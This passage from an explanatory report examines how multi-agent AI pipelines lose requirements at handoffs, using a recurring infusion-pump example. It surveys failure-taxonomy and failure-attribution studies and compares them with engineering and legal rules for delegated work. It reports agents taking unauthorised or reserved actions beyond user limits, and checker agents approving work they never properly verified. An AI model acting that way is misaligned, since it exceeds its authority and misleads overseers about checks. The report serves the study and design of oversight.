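A high failure rate can come from a model's limited ability rather than from the handoff. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had one agent read a request and brief two workers, and another agent merge the workers' proposals into a decision. With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the final decision broke at least one of the user's requirements in 62.5 per cent of runs with free-text handoffs and 56.2 per cent with a structured format. But when the software supplied a perfect list of requirements and checked the decision against it, the system still failed to produce an acceptable decision in 39.6 per cent of runs and had to refuse to act. The small model therefore probably could not have avoided many of the original violations even with full information. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b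 and gemma-4-12b, broke requirements in only 2.8 and 8.3 per cent of runs with the structured format.

The choice of model mattered as much in bank compliance work. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) used tasks in which an agent had to discover a fact about a customer and get it across two handoffs to the agent that needed it. Agents running Qwen2.5-32B lost the fact in 9 of 16 cases in a fixed pipeline and in 22 of 26 when a main agent delegated to helpers. With GPT-4.1-mini, they lost it in 1 of 30 and 1 of 18. Some of the lost facts were warnings about a customer. Others would have cleared the customer, and without them the next agent escalated a harmless case. The counts are small, and the agents did the job poorly in general, handling only 8 of 596 cases fully in line with policy.

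The largest test, by Xu and colleagues, suggests that a better model does not fully solve the problem. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any in Sun and colleagues' experiment, lost the user's limit in 44.7 per cent of runs, but very rarely took unauthorised actions as a result. The researchers then kept Sol as the lead agent and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano to carry out the work. In teams with a supervisor, unauthorised actions rose from 1.0 to 24.9 per cent. The all-Sol teams had damaged records too, but their stronger executors had been cautious enough not to exploit them.

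Agents can also overstep a limit that was passed on intact. In a three-level hierarchy of Qwen3.7 Plus agents, an AI judge found the limit weakened or missing in 1.3 per cent of runs, but agents took reserved actions in 33.5 per cent. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that people found in a test sample, which is far too few to explain the difference. Keeping the record intact would not have prevented most of those actions.

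In the Sol teams, 92 per cent of the losses occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the user's request. The agent that issued a payment or sent a file could be several steps later in the pipeline.

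## Studies of failed agent runs: where errors begin and which agent is blamed

Sun et al. and Xu et al. knew where to look for a lost requirement because they had put it into the task themselves. A developer whose agents have just produced a wrong answer doesn't know in advance where to look. The log of one run can be more than 15,000 lines long, and the mistake may have started with a different agent, many steps before anyone noticed it. Since 2025, researchers have collected failed runs to learn what usually goes wrong, and have tested whether AI models can find the agent and the step where a failure began.

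### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the first large classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read about 150 runs from five multi-agent systems and noted every kind of failure they saw, without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely. OpenAI's o1 model applied the finished list to 1,642 runs of seven systems on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

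| Group | Failures, with their shares |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps, 15.7%; not recognising when to stop, 12.4%; disobeying the task's requirements, 11.8%; losing the conversation history, 2.8%; stepping outside an assigned role, 1.5% |
| Between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning, 13.2%; drifting off the task, 7.4%; not asking for clarification, 6.8%; restarting the conversation, 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input, 1.9%; withholding information, 0.85% |
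| Checking (24%) | Checking wrongly, 9.1%; checking incompletely or not at all, 8.2%; stopping too early, 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to be shares of all the labelled failures, not of runs.

Withholding information is the rarest failure on the list. Together with lost history, restarts and ignored input, it makes up less than 8 per cent of the total. Wrong or incomplete checks make up 17 per cent. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents checked only superficial things, such as whether code compiled, even when their instructions asked for a thorough check. One system's chess program passed its reviews without being tested against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the overall aim of the task, that system's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same underlying model.

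Some failures can fit more than one label, so the figures for each label are less exact than their decimal places imply. In one run, a specialist agent knew what form a username had to take but didn't tell the supervisor agent, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate withholding, but it could also illustrate a failure to ask for clarification. They acknowledge that missing information can have several causes that look alike in a log. The o1 model also missed 23 per cent of the failures that experts had marked in a test sample.

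Most of the runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or older models, and the systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. Current models do far better on this kind of work, so the shares are probably a poor guide to what goes wrong in a pipeline built in late 2026. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. The gain from the added check supports this conjecture. But the model also matters in their data. In one system doing programming tasks, GPT-4o had 39 per cent fewer failures in the system-design group than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

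### Corrections that changed nothing

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks in which groups of agents, usually three, five or seven, debated questions from finance, medicine, ethics, coding and general knowledge. In most debates, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise its answer over at most five rounds.

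The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round, using a small OpenAI model to summarise and label most of them. A debate could have several labels. Three people also annotated each of 200 failed debates, and the automatic labels matched their agreed judgements fairly well.

| What happened | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
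| Agents kept a wrong interpretation after a correction or a rival interpretation appeared | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Agents agreed too early, without checking | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Agents ignored a useful correction, test result or warning | 494 | 15.4% |
| Agents ignored evidence or a tool's output, or did not share it | 300 | 9.3% |
| An agent had relevant information and did not pass it on clearly | 29 | 0.9% |

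The figure of 300 includes both evidence that agents never shared and evidence that they shared but others ignored, so it can't show how often information failed to arrive. The last row is clearer. Plain withholding is rare there, as it is in MAST, although MAST's percentage is of failures and this one is of debates.

These low figures seem hard to reconcile with the experiments in which agents dropped or weakened a requirement in a large share of runs. Part of the explanation is probably the debate format. Everyone could read everyone else's answer from the second round on, so an agent seldom had information that the others lacked. The tasks also had right answers but no forbidden actions, which means that there were few blockers to lose. And a collection of failed runs leaves out the lucky ones. If the bag in the infusion-pump example had really held 1 mg/mL, the run would have counted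 as a success, even though three agents had lost the pharmacist's check between them. (This explanation is an inference. Pitre and colleagues do say that their debates leave out software development, work through shared files and other long jobs.)

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. Agents failed to recover from an error in 37 per cent of the successful debates and 94 per cent of the failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends more on correcting errors than on avoiding them.

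That is plausible, but the definitions account for some of the difference. A failure to recover means that the group did not repair an error or did not keep the better-supported answer, which is rare in groups that end up with the right answer. The labelling instructions for the two sets also differed, so Pitre and colleagues rely only on the large gaps.

Adding agents did not significantly reduce failures. The group overrode a correct minority and ended up wrong in 11.4 per cent of three-agent debates and 17.7 per cent of seven-agent debates. The share of debates in which a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority fell from 7.9 to 2.5 per cent. So a team that adds reviewers hoping one will notice a problem also needs a way for that reviewer to stop the work.

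### What each agent had been told

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a pipeline to fail. The first benchmark for it, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs, and experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models tested on Who&When named the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of runs but the right step in only about 13 per cent.

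Chen and colleagues argue that part of the problem was the logs in Who&When, which recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. Such a log can show that an agent searched for the wrong thing, but not whether another agent told it to. By their count, in at least 21 per cent of the runs a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

They therefore built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under a lead agent; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that edits software. They recorded every request to the language model, every reply and every use of tools, so the log includes exactly what each agent could see. Of 380 runs, 220 failed. Experts labelled the failed runs independently, then settled the uncertain cases together. The benchmark also includes the runnable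 systems, so researchers can restart a run from a chosen step and change something.

Chen and colleagues tested five methods. In the first two columns of results, the model also received the correct answer to the task, as a developer would when working on a known test case.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step without the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
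| Halve the log repeatedly | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Read step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Let an agent search the log | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Search the log, then rerun suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

Even the best method named the wrong step two times in three. Accuracy also depended heavily on what the logs contained. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the searching agent's accuracy fell from 66 to 54 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and from 30 to 17 per cent for identifying the step.

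In the pump example, the fourth agent's output shows only that it started the pump. Without the input it received at the handoff, which contained two numbers and no instruction to wait, an investigator could easily conclude that the agent had ignored a warning it never received.

Roughly half of the failures began with agents that searched the web, ran programs or edited code, and 18 to 29 per cent with agents that planned or coordinated the work. In Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the decisive steps clustered near the start of the run. Early errors were also the hardest to find in Magentic-One. Attribution was correct for 8 per cent of failures in the first third of a run, 19 per cent in the middle and 52 per cent in the last third. A bad plan may do no visible damage until another agent tries to carry it out. If the same pattern holds for lost limits, most of those lost by GPT-5.6 Sol's teams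 would be hard to trace, since Xu and colleagues found that these teams lost the user's limit mostly at the first handoff.

### Checking one handoff at a time

In *BLADE* (October 2026), Guo, Long and Zhang present a method that looks for errors at the handoffs themselves. They observe that tracing where an agent got its information doesn't show whether the agent used it properly. In one of their examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. A chart of who relied on whom would look the same if the program had made the error and the agent had copied it faithfully.

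BLADE works in three stages, all using Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text. For each step in a run, Jev first estimates which earlier step it mainly relies on and whether it repeats, contradicts or repairs an earlier one. BLADE then picks at most two likely sources for each step, and Jev classifies how the step used them. The options include faithful use, misinterpretation, passing on an existing error, and treating an assumption or unverified claim as established fact. In the last stage, Jev uses the whole run and these findings to pick the decisive step, which can be one that the earlier stages did not flag.

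The label for treating an assumption as fact fits the second agent in the pump example well, because that agent recorded an assumed concentration as a known one. The third agent is harder to label. It left out the reminder about the pharmacist, and none of the nine labels describes leaving out a condition, though "misinterpretation" comes closest.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs without giving it the correct answers. The runs came from Who&When and *Who&When Pro* (2026). *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error at a known step.

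| Source of the runs | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step | Right step when reading the whole log at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN (debate) | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
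| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT (pipeline) | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |
| Average of the five | | 66.8% | 57.6% | 52.0% |

BLADE had the best or equal-best step accuracy of the eight methods on all five sets. Its largest gain over reading the whole log at once was on the one system organised as a pipeline. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the other seven methods to run on Jev, in at least one case without a tool that the original used, so those methods might do better in their original form.

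The average of 57.6 per cent overstates how well BLADE finds errors in real failures. The hand-built teams in Who&When also ran on Magentic-One, but BLADE found the right step in only 31 per cent of their runs, compared with 81 per cent of the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors. Differences in tasks and run lengths may explain some of this gap, but inserted errors are probably also easier to spot than those the agents made themselves. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, a progress record disagreed with the log only at the inserted step, which could reveal the answer, so Guo and colleagues had to delete that record before testing.

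Checking the handoffs helped. Links between steps alone improved results on three of four sets and slightly worsened them on the fourth. Adding judgements about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four. But a flagged handoff is not enough to identify the decisive step. In the Who&When runs, a step with a suspected misuse of its source was the decisive one 11.9 per cent of the time, against 5.2 per cent for other steps.

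The whole test cost about $1.90 in model use, so a company could afford to screen every failed run this way and have a person review the flagged handoffs.

### One run, two culprits

All these accuracy figures depend on labels that people assigned under a particular rule, and the rule differs between benchmarks. In another invented version of the infusion-pump case, the hospital adds a checking agent to the pipeline. The order is again for 2 mg an hour, and the pharmacy's record correctly states that the bag holds 2 mg/mL.

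| Step | What the agent does | If only this step had gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Writes 1 mg/mL in the plan without opening the pharmacy's record | With the right concentration, the patient gets the right dose |
| 2. Calculator | Correctly works out 2 mL/h from the plan | It made no error to correct |
| 3. Checker | Has the job of comparing the plan with the pharmacy's record, but approves the plan without opening it | With a proper check, the error comes to light before the pump starts |
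| 4. Pump agent | Starts the pump at the approved rate | It made no error to correct |

The patient gets 4 mg an hour, twice the correct dose. Under the rule Guo and colleagues take from Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones allowed to change. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. The planner's error and the checker's both qualify, so the blame goes to the planner, whose error came first.

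Chen and colleagues instead look for the step at which failure became inevitable. The run was still recoverable after the planner's mistake, because the checker, whose job was to catch such mistakes, had not yet acted. Failure became inevitable when the checker approved the plan, so they blame the checker. A diagnostic method that named the planner would be scored as correct on one benchmark and incorrect on the other, even though nobody disagrees about what happened.

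Each rule suits a different question. A developer needs to look at the planner to find out how the wrong number got into the plan, and at the checker to find out why the safeguard failed. The hospital should probably fix both the planner and the checker.

The second rule depends heavily on job descriptions. If the checker's instructions had covered only the arithmetic, it would have done its job, and the blame would return to the planner. Real job descriptions can be disputed, as they were for the firm that reviewed the Florida bridge. Chen and colleagues also give a formal definition, under which failure is inevitable only once every possible continuation fails. Read literally, this definition could shift the blame to the pump agent, because it could have opened the pharmacy's record on its own initiative. Their principle that roles matter prevents this, since checking the concentration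 was not the pump agent's job.

The original pump example, with no checker, is difficult under either rule. The second agent weakened the first agent's warning, but the third agent might have dropped the warning even if it had received it in full, so it is unclear whether the second agent's omission was decisive. Reruns like those of Chen and colleagues can test this, though an agent may behave differently each time.

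Some disagreements remain even when everyone uses the same instructions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good approach. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code.

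The team's benchmark therefore keeps every expert's answer and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them, so a step that all three chose is the first to fix. Models scored much higher by this standard when the team sampled several answers from each, and the team concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. That is probably partly right, but a model that gives several answers also has more chances to match an expert.

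Neither rule identifies who is answerable, and neither does a vote among experts. The planner and the checker might be the same model with different instructions. If they are, a developer learns only which instructions to change from "blaming" one of them. The hospital chose to let the checker's approval start the pump, and it will have to explain that choice whichever agent is blamed in a benchmark. In the Hyatt case, the Missouri court judged the engineers' conduct as a whole, so it did not need to find a single decisive error.

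## Written rules for delegated work: who designs, who checks and who answers

Failure attribution begins after something has gone wrong, but engineers who pass part of a design to another firm often work under rules that specify in advance who designs it, checks it and answers for it. Missouri, where the Hyatt walkways fell, now has such a rule of less than a page.

### A round trip in four steps

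The state's licensing board, now called the Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors, and Professional Landscape Architects, adopted the rule in 2008 and amended it in 2018. The rule, 20 CSR 2030-21.020, covers delegated design, in which the engineer of record passes part of a project's design to an engineer at another firm, the "specialty engineer". The work has to make a round trip:

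1. The engineer of record sets out in writing how far the delegated work extends and gives complete design criteria, performance specifications and any other requirements.
2. The specialty engineer follows those requirements strictly, or clearly lists any exceptions in writing when submitting the work.
3. The specialty engineer designs the delegated part, or personally supervises the people who do, then seals, signs and dates it and sends it to the engineer of record.
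4. The engineer of record reviews the work and confirms in writing that it meets the written requirements and fits the engineer's intent for the project.

An architect who leads a project can delegate engineering work by the same steps.

Under this rule, G.C.E. would have had to write down the loads on the Hyatt connection and ask another engineer to design it. That engineer could have proposed two rods instead of one, but only as a written exception, and G.C.E. would then have had to confirm the result in writing. The rule is also safer when nothing is written. On a natural reading, the engineer of record remains responsible for any work not delegated in writing, regardless of who anyone thinks is doing it.

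The final confirmation has two parts because a design can meet every written requirement and still be unsafe if the requirements were wrong or incomplete. Checking the design against the intent for the project may catch such errors, but it takes more knowledge. The board's original text, in *Professional Engineering* (2008), let engineers delegate only work in their own discipline. The current text has no such limit, so an engineer of record may have to confirm work in a field they know less well.

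### Three options for each steel connection

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) has more detailed rules for connections, the kind of part that failed at the Hyatt. Its *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2022) sets out trade custom and applies to a project unless the contract provides otherwise. Section 3.2.3 requires the owner's lead designer, usually the engineer of record, to choose one of three options for each connection and mark the choice in the design documents.

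| Option | Who designs the connection | What the lead designer supplies | Who else has responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete design | The lead designer | The full design, down to the welds, bolts and steel grades | The fabricator, for accurate dimensions and parts that fit |
| 2. Selection or completion | An experienced steel detailer, working from tables and other approved references | The loads, a schematic view and any limits on connection types | The fabricator, for accurate dimensions and parts that fit |
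| 3. Delegated design | A licensed engineer working for the fabricator | The loads, a schematic view, any limits and a list of the calculations to send back | The fabricator, for accurate dimensions and parts that fit; its engineer, for the connection design |

Under every option, the lead designer reviews and approves the connection details and remains responsible for the safety of the whole structure. AISC's reason is that only the lead designer has all the information needed to judge how a connection affects the rest of the building.

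A detailer may not take on a connection that needs engineering judgement. This restriction would have ruled out Option 2 for the Hyatt's box beams. Delegating the design to the fabricator's engineer involves the most paperwork. The fabricator first sends sample calculations for each type of connection, and the lead designer confirms in writing that they meet the requirements or explains what to change. This can expose a misunderstanding before anyone repeats it in hundreds of connections. The fabricator's engineer later confirms in writing that the drawings correctly include the finished designs. The lead designer must still review the drawings and calculations after that.

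The code also requires a fabricator who wants to change a connection to notify the lead designer and the owner's construction representative in writing before sending the drawings. By some accounts, Havens never put its request in writing. When a changed connection arrives without written notice, the missing notice is a warning sign.

Under the code, the fabricator must promptly report any discrepancy found in the documents but has no duty to look for one. A detailer who mistakes a rough sketch for a finished design, as the one at WRW did, might therefore comply fully with the code. Protection against this mistake has to come from the lead designer's mark beside the connection.

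### Do the rules prevent failures?

The Missouri rule and the AISC code set out what engineers must do, but they don't show whether doing it prevents failures. Testing this fairly would be difficult because collapses are rare, and a state that adopts such a rule may also change its building codes or inspections in the same period.

Case histories provide some indirect evidence. AISC traces the lead designer's responsibility for the whole structure back to at least the 1927 edition of its code, so the principle was more than fifty years old when the walkways fell. Neither that principle nor the statute in the *Duncan* case led anyone to calculate the strength of the connection. The steps in the current Missouri rule seem more promising because each one requires a particular person to write something down, and a missing document is easier to notice than someone's failure to consider a problem.

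But a firm can produce the document without doing the work. G.C.E. reported checking walkways it hadn't checked, and the reviewer of the Florida bridge sealed its certificates without analysing the joints. Such rules probably help more when firms misunderstand each other than when one gives a false assurance.

The closest thing to a controlled test is Sun and colleagues' experiment with AI agents. Restoring all four parts of a blocker eliminated forbidden actions, but the agents had been instructed to obey any explicit blocker. A firm that is behind schedule may be less likely than these agents to obey one.

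### The Missouri steps at the infusion pump

To apply the rule to the infusion pump, the hospital must first decide who takes the place of the engineer of record. Suppose it chooses the pharmacist on duty. The order is for 2 mg an hour. The agents have assumed the bag's concentration is 1 mg/mL, but it is 2 mg/mL.

| Missouri step | Handoff record |
|---|---|
| Written criteria | Pharmacist to agents: "Dose 2 mg/h. Concentration not confirmed. Propose a rate and state the concentration it depends on. Do not start the pump." |
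| Written exceptions | Calculating agent: "No confirmed concentration available. 2 mL/h is correct only at 1 mg/mL." |
| Seal | The identity and version of the agent that proposed the settings, with the time |
| Written confirmation | Pharmacist, after reading the bag: "Bag holds 2 mg/mL. Rate of 2 mL/h rejected." |

The agent then recalculates the rate as 2 mg/h ÷ 2 mg/mL = 1 mL/h, and the pharmacist confirms it before the pump starts.

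The biggest change under the Missouri rule is that the result goes back to the person who set the criteria, who is the most likely to notice that a condition has disappeared. In the original pipeline, agents only passed records forward and sent nothing back to the party whose condition they were supposed to meet.

The seal is harder to adapt to AI agents, which have no licence to lose. An engineer's seal matters partly because the engineer can lose the right to use it. Another Missouri rule, *Design of Fire Suppression Systems*, may be a better model. It lets a certified technician lay out a sprinkler system if a qualified engineer specifies the design criteria and then reviews and approves the technician's drawings. In the hospital, the agents would do the technician's job, and the pharmacist would set the criteria and review and approve the agents' work.

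If the written criteria had instead given 1 mg/mL as a fact, the agents would have had no exception to report, and their settings would have matched the criteria. To catch the error, the pharmacist would have to look at the bag and check whether the settings would give the patient the intended 2 mg an hour.

If an agent writes the criteria, they may be faulty. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a lead agent left out one of the user's limits when it restated the request. The reviewer therefore needs the original request as well as the criteria.

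### When agents delegate to other agents

Missouri's rule describes one engineer delegating to another, but an AI agent may delegate to an agent that delegates again. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a scheme for such chains. Before handing over a task, an agent would have to specify the other agent's role, its resource limits, how often it must report and what certificates it needs. The delegating agent could hand over only work whose outcome somebody can verify. If a task is too vague or complex to verify, the agent would keep splitting it until each piece can be verified.

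At each handoff, an agent could pass on only the permissions that the smaller task requires, so the agent calculating the pump's rate could not start the pump. An agent would remain accountable for work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A would hold B liable for C's mistakes, and B would have to seek compensation from C. When the work comes back, A would check what B did and that B verified C's part, using signed credentials.

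This resembles G.C.E.'s non-delegable duty under Missouri law. But agents have no money of their own, so "A holds B liable" has to mean that the company behind A has a claim against the company behind B.

The Missouri step for written exceptions would give an agent a fixed occasion to object, which could help with requests in its "zone of indifference" that it would otherwise carry out uncritically. But the agent might still report no exceptions when it should report one, because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them. Tomašev and colleagues expect this tendency to cause problems like those of the "authority gradient" in aviation, where large differences in rank or experience can stop people from communicating well. A senior person may leave out details that a junior doesn't know, and the junior may not dare to ask.

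For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". They think it unreasonable to expect a user to audit an agent several delegations away. Instead, at agreed points in the chain, an agent would either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo.

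The obvious place for a firebreak in the pump pipeline is just before the pump starts. Accepting liability there would help the patient's family get compensation but would not prevent the overdose, so stopping looks like the better choice. However, stopping may mean that a patient who needs the drug has to wait for it.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that checks add delay and expense, and that competing agents may skip them to be faster or cheaper. They therefore want mandatory checks for some kinds of work, including the handling of health data. They would also let agents bypass the whole scheme for short, low-stakes tasks whose outcome is nearly certain. This exemption is sensible, but it depends on someone judging the stakes correctly. Dividing 2 by 1 is a short task and its result is certain, so an agent that saw only the arithmetic could easily conclude that the rate needed no check.

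### Who answers in law

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act also requires written agreements for some delegated work. It deals with "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses and the safety components of some regulated products. The provider of such a system, broadly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must meet the act's safety requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

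*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, explains that the aim is to let providers comply fully when they rely on other companies' products. It also notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the act suggest.

If a hospital gave a general-purpose AI system a new purpose that made the system high-risk, the hospital would become its provider, even unintentionally, and take over the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to supply technical documents and access for testing, and tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes". If the original provider knew that its agent tended to drop warnings from summaries, it would presumably have to disclose that.

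The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The separate requirement for a written agreement has no such exception, and it isn't obvious from the text how the two would work together if a hospital ignored the restriction.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, and they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*Article 113 entry into force and application*). An agent that served as a safety component of an infusion pump would probably fall under the later date, because the pump is a medical device.

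Even then, an Article 25 agreement could do only part of what the Missouri rule does. The companies might sign it years before a particular patient arrives, so it could describe the agent's general weaknesses to the hospital but couldn't record that the concentration in that patient's bag is unconfirmed. Article 25 also divides up duties to comply with the act but leaves open who compensates an injured patient.

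California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses one part of that question. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains that defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the pump case, neither the hospital nor the agents' developers could escape liability by saying that the fourth agent made its own decision.

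Srinivasan objects that such laws assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer. A main agent from one company may choose helper agents from two others while it works, so no person selected the combination. Srinivasan argues that AB 316 does not specify which company is barred from using the defence in such a case. That seems too pessimistic, because by this description the law bars all of them. Dividing the damages among the companies is a harder problem. An injured patient may also struggle to prove which company's agent caused the harm if nobody recorded what the agents sent each other.

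The method of division can greatly affect how much the patient collects. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds three companies 50, 30 and 20 per cent at fault, but the company with the 20 per cent share is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the patient collects $800,000. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable for the whole sum, so the patient can collect the full $1 million from the other two.

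Srinivasan suggests both methods and a third, in which courts would presume that the main agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer proved otherwise. The third method is close to the steel industry's reasoning about the lead designer, who best understands the whole project. But the developer of a general-purpose agent may know nothing about the hospital's drugs or pumps, and in that case the hospital understands the whole system better.

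### Agents from different organisations

A hospital that runs every agent itself can impose any of these steps on its own authority. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, in which several organisations' agents work under shared rules, and from open environments, which have no central authority. An organisation can leave singular governance by accident if a supplier or customer starts using an agent to deal with its agent, because part of the pipeline is then outside the organisation's control.

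The same word may then mean different things on each side. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. They note that a standard form doesn't remove the problem, since two organisations can fill in the same field with different meanings. Suppose an outside firm mixes the hospital's drugs, and its agent marks a bag "confirmed". The firm may mean that the label matches the order, while the hospital thinks somebody tested the liquid. Reid and colleagues want the organisations to define such terms in their agreement, test their agents together and decide beforehand how to settle disputes.

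Changes in authority may also fail to reach the other side in time. In another of their invented examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new one. If both sides belonged to one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller has a deal and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

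Reid and colleagues propose that agents recheck their authority before each consequential action, and that a cooling-off period be added before a deal becomes final. Rechecking authority would also suit the pump, but a cooling-off period would not, because nobody can take back a drug already in the patient's blood.

Missouri's rule was written for work between firms, which is also the situation here, but the engineers on both sides hold licences that a public board can take away, and they share professional training and vocabulary. Two companies' agents have neither the licences nor the shared background, so their owners have to create by contract much of what the engineers could take for granted.

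### A person who takes the blame

Putting a person's name on an approval can be unfair to that person. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, protecting the system and the organisations behind it. The term, which they take from Elish (2019), is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

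The pharmacist could easily end up in this position. Suppose the approval screen shows "2 mL/h, 1 mg/mL" and a button marked "Approve". A pharmacist in another building who could not see the bag and had other requests waiting would be confirming very little. After an overdose, the log would still show a pharmacist's approval.

The objection is a good one against rules that only name a person. It has less force if that person can find out what they need to know and can refuse. A pharmacist who has the bag in hand, and whose refusal keeps the pump from starting, has real control over this risk. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent, pause its work, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions where possible. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. A hospital that did this would learn whether its approval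 process worked before a patient was harmed.

Tomašev and colleagues would deliberately make approval harder in uncertain cases, for example by asking the reviewer for a written reason. They admit that too many such requests cause alarm fatigue, in which people start ignoring warnings. Reviewers can also lose their skills if agents do all the routine work and leave them only the difficult cases. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping people in practice by giving them some tasks an agent could do, though a manager trying to cut costs may find that hard to defend.

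Strict liability would also help the pharmacist, because the hospital and its suppliers would have to pay for the harm whether or not anyone was personally to blame.

### More approvals than anyone can read

Control also takes time. Suppose agents produce 400 items a day that need approval, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours, so the organisation would need 12.5 reviewers doing nothing else for eight hours a day. If it had only one, that person would have 72 seconds for each item.

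Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that organisations using agents to write software are heading for this situation. They define a responsibility vacuum as a case in which someone makes an irreversible decision, but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available. Here, the reviewer has the authority but not the time. This would also be a responsibility gap in the sense used for the pump, because the reviewer has a duty to prevent harm but cannot do so.

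In their model, G is the rate at which agents produce decisions for approval and H is the rate at which people can properly review them. In the example above, with one reviewer, G is 400 a day and H is 32. While G stays at or below H, the reviewer can understand each decision. Once G is far enough above H, they argue, review becomes a ritual in which people approve work because the automatic tests passed. An approval looks the same in the records whether or not anyone read the work.

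Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding more automatic tests makes this worse. Each test gives a busy reviewer another quick reason to approve the work and less reason to examine it. After a failure, the reviewer can cite the tests, but the tests may have relied on an agent's own report that it had finished, so tracing the decision back never leads to anyone who understood it.

The argument rests on reasoning and simplified examples, without data. It shows that a large enough volume of work will overwhelm any fixed number of reviewers, which is hard to dispute, but it does not establish the paper's claim that review collapses suddenly at some threshold. The time a review takes also depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Nobody can understand a large change to a program in seventy-two seconds, but a pharmacist can easily read the concentration on a bag in that time, if the record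 includes an instruction to do so. An automatic check can also help when it tests the condition itself, for instance by scanning the bag.

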